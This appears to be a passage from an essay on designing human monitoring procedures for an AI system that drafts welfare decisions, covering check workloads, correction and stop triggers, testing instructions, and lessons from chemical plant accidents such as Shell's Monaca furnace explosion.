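These checks have to fit into the day. As before, reading a case takes five minutes, a full check another 20 and an override another 30, and the officer works for 450 minutes. If 20 per cent of drafts are refusals, she fully checks 24 per cent of all drafts. If 5 per cent of those need an override, the average case takes

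5 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.24 × 0.05 × 30 ≈ 10.2 minutes.

She can therefore decide about 44 cases a day, not the 60 in her target. The office can lower the target, employ about a third more officers, or require fewer checks, but it can't avoid the choice by wording the instruction better.

The random checks cover few approvals, but they would catch a widespread new fault fairly soon. Ten officers would together check about 18 approvals a day. If an update made 5 per cent of approvals wrong, the first day's sample would have a 60 per cent chance of including a wrong one, and the first week's sample would have a 99 per cent chance.

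To replace "when necessary", the office needs one trigger for correcting a draft and another for stopping the system. The first could be a difference of more than €20 a month in income or rent. The second could be three corrections by one officer in a day for the same reason. Counting corrections for any reason would cause more false alarms. Each officer makes about ten full checks a day. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong even when the system is working normally, one of the ten officers would reach three corrections by chance about every nine working days. With five equally common kinds of error, an officer would reach three for the same reason by chance about once in 175 working days.

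Precise triggers can discourage people from acting unless a trigger is met. Most of the nuclear crews that Roth and colleagues tested at one plant thought they had to wait for an explicit limit before starting the emergency pumps. Similarly, an officer might approve a draft that gets the income right but wrongly treats a lodger as the claimant's husband. She needs permission to act on unlisted errors, which leaves some room for judgement and therefore some ambiguity.

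She also needs authority to stop the system without asking, because wrong refusals could go out while she waits for an answer. Finally, the office has to rank her duties, as ICAO did when it gave resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. If the checks come before the daily target, some claimants will wait longer for a decision. The office should openly accept that delay rather than leave each officer to decide whether the checks are worth it.

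The FAA advises writers to use imperative verbs, put the condition before the action and give each step its own line. In that form, the duty might read:

> The officer named on the claim follows these steps.
>
> 1. Check every draft refusal before it goes out. Check every draft approval that the system marks.
> 2. Enter the claimant's monthly income and rent from the original documents. The draft's figures then appear.
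> 3. IF either figure differs from the draft by more than €20, THEN correct the draft.
> 4. IF anything else looks wrong, THEN set the draft aside and decide the claim yourself.
> 5. IF you correct three drafts in one day for the same reason, THEN hold all drafts and phone the duty supervisor. You do not need permission. Only the duty supervisor releases the drafts.
> 6. IF you run out of time, THEN leave the unchecked drafts for the next working day. These checks take priority over the daily target.

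The reasons for these steps belong in a training document. The FAA thinks procedures work best when crews understand the reasons for them, but it wants those reasons kept out of the procedures themselves.

### How to find conflicts before use

A manager can start by choosing one scenario and reading every document that applies to it. For a day with 60 claims, she would find that the officer runs out of time once the system proposes to refuse eight of them. This conflict involves the target, the rule on refusals and the length of the working day, so she could miss it if she compared the documents two at a time.

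The next step is to ask each officer separately what they would do. If a manager asks them together, the first answer may influence the rest. If she asks whether the instruction is clear, they may all say yes while understanding it differently. When one officer in five reads it differently from the others, interviewing five officers gives a 67 per cent chance of including at least one who does, and interviewing ten gives an 89 per cent chance. The manager also has to compare the answers with what the instruction's author meant, because all the officers may share the same misreading.

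Simulations can reveal conflicts that appear only under time pressure. NASA's 2016 report on designing flight deck procedures, by Barshi, Degani and others, includes evaluation in the design process. The FAA suggests a trial period, followed by feedback and revision, and wants airlines to review procedures periodically with the pilots who use them. The welfare office could give officers a day's worth of old claims with some errors added and watch which steps they skip.

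A computer can search more systematically if someone first turns the rules into formulas, such as the equation that shares out the officer's 450 minutes. A program could then find the limit on refusals by itself. This works well for numbers, but to encode a phrase such as "good reason", a person has to choose one meaning, which removes the ambiguity before the program can find it. A formal proof also covers only the cases in its model. The proof of the TCAS logic, for example, covers two aircraft but not three.

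Language models can work from the original wording, which makes them attractive for long manuals. A manual with 200 instructions has 19,900 pairs to compare. If 40 pairs conflict, and a model finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would report 36 real conflicts and about 199 false ones. A person could sort through those 235 reports, but not the roughly 4,000 that a 20 per cent false alarm rate would produce. The aviation guidance is too old to evaluate such models, so an office would have to test one on its own documents by planting contradictions and counting how many the model finds.

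These checks need repeating whenever a document changes. The FAA warns that a change to one procedure can affect others that refer to it, and recommends avoiding such references where possible. An update to the AI system can also affect procedures, even if no one has edited a document.

### Do revised procedures improve monitoring?

The FAA says that effective procedures, along with training and crews who follow both, can "significantly" improve monitoring, but it gives no measurements to support this. It also doesn't report whether crews missed fewer altitude changes after the airline dropped its announcement at 10,000 feet. That change was probably an improvement, but this conclusion relies on the airline's judgement.

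The experiments on individual feedback and on information about reliability come closest to testing what a monitoring procedure should contain, but neither compared an old procedure with a new one. They therefore give some indirect support for recording each person's checks and for telling people where a system is weak. The advice on wording, triggers and takeover rests mainly on experience.

The welfare office could test its new instruction by giving it to a random half of its officers and planting errors in the drafts that both halves receive. Suppose officers catch 40 per cent of errors under the old instruction, and the office hopes for 60 per cent under the new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, it needs about

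(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

planted errors in each group. It would need more in practice, because some officers are better at this than others. Waiting for natural errors would take far longer. If one draft in 1,000 were wrong, each group would have to handle about 94,000 cases, and someone would have to establish the right answer in all of them. The office would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a claimant.

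Comparing results before and after the change would be easier but less convincing. The AI system might have improved in the meantime, or officers might have checked more carefully for a few weeks because the instruction was new.

### The case against more procedure

The rewritten duty has about 125 words instead of seven. Forty duties of that length would fill a 5,000-word manual, and busy officers might not read it. The FAA warns that people pay less attention to warnings when there are too many, and that a longer checklist takes more time and is more likely to be interrupted. The manual's writers also can't foresee everything, which is one reason for the bottom-up view of rules that Hale and Borys describe, in which skilled operators adapt the rules to the situation.

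A more basic objection is that some hazards call for equipment rather than instructions, and a recent accident at a chemical plant supports it. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes the findings of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene. To clean a carbon trap on one furnace, workers had closed two motor-driven valves that separated the furnace from the rest of the process. On 4 June 2025, an engineer who had never done this task was helping to return the furnace to service and opened a valve by mistake. With both valves open, flammable gas flowed back into the furnace, reached the lit burners and exploded six minutes after the mistaken command.

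Nobody died or suffered a serious injury, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, but Shell put the damage at about $95 million. The company had identified this backflow as a potentially fatal hazard and relied on 11 administrative controls to prevent it, which worked only if managers and workers knew and followed the company's policies. The firm that licensed the furnace technology had provided engineered controls against backflow, but Shell had not set them up for use while workers were reopening the two valves.

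Controls that depend on the same people do not fail independently. If 11 controls each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, they would all fail together once in 100 billion times. But if one time in 100 the person doing the job doesn't know the policies, and this defeats every control, then all 11 fail together at least once in 100 times. Adding a twelfth instruction for the same person would not change that figure much.

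The engineer's screen was also confusing. It showed three nearly identical valves whose labels differed only in the last digit, and the engineer could open one without confirming the choice. An instruction to read the last digit carefully would still have relied on the same engineer's attention at that moment.

The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends that Shell install an engineered control against backflow that works in every mode of operation. It also recommends that Shell look for other hazards it controls only by administrative means, and adopt a safer design or an engineered control wherever one could kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial damage.

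The Monaca accident is good evidence that multiple instructions can all fail at once. It is weaker evidence about unclear instructions, since neither account reports that the 11 controls contradicted one another. It also can't show how often such controls work, because the board doesn't investigate the times when a worker follows the policy and no accident happens.

The same board still sees a use for procedures. Five weeks earlier, in the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026), its chairperson, Steve Owens, had blamed a fatal explosion at a steel company's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, partly on "an ad hoc informal procedure". The explosion happened while workers were flushing a gas valve with water. The board recommended written policies and procedures for that job, according to the Associated Press' *Safety board releases final report on plant blast* (2026).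 The Clairton workers lacked a proper instruction, unlike the people at Monaca, who had instructions but no physical barrier.

Equipment can also make monitoring harder by giving operators too many alarms or none at all. At the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio, where a fire killed two workers in 2022, operators received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board releases video on fatal BP-Husky refinery fire* reports the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) finding that the number of alarms contributed to delays and errors in responding to critical ones. The CSB's report on a fatal 2021 explosion at a plant in Columbus, Ohio, criticised the company for relying on an operator to notice, without an alarm, that a mixing device had stopped.

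Someone still has to know when to intervene, even where good safeguards exist. A safeguard covers only the hazards its designers anticipated, and only while it is switched on and set up correctly. The controller at Überlingen did not know that maintenance had removed his visual alert. Owens drew a similar conclusion from Monaca, calling for staff with experience of the critical tasks they are given as well as a control system that is easy to understand.

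The welfare office can use this argument to shorten its instruction. Software could compare the income figures, block a refusal until the officer has entered hers, and hold all drafts after three similar corrections. Steps 3 and 5 would then need only a few words each. The officer would still have to recognise a claim the software has misinterpreted, and the duty supervisor would need a rule for when the drafts are safe to release.
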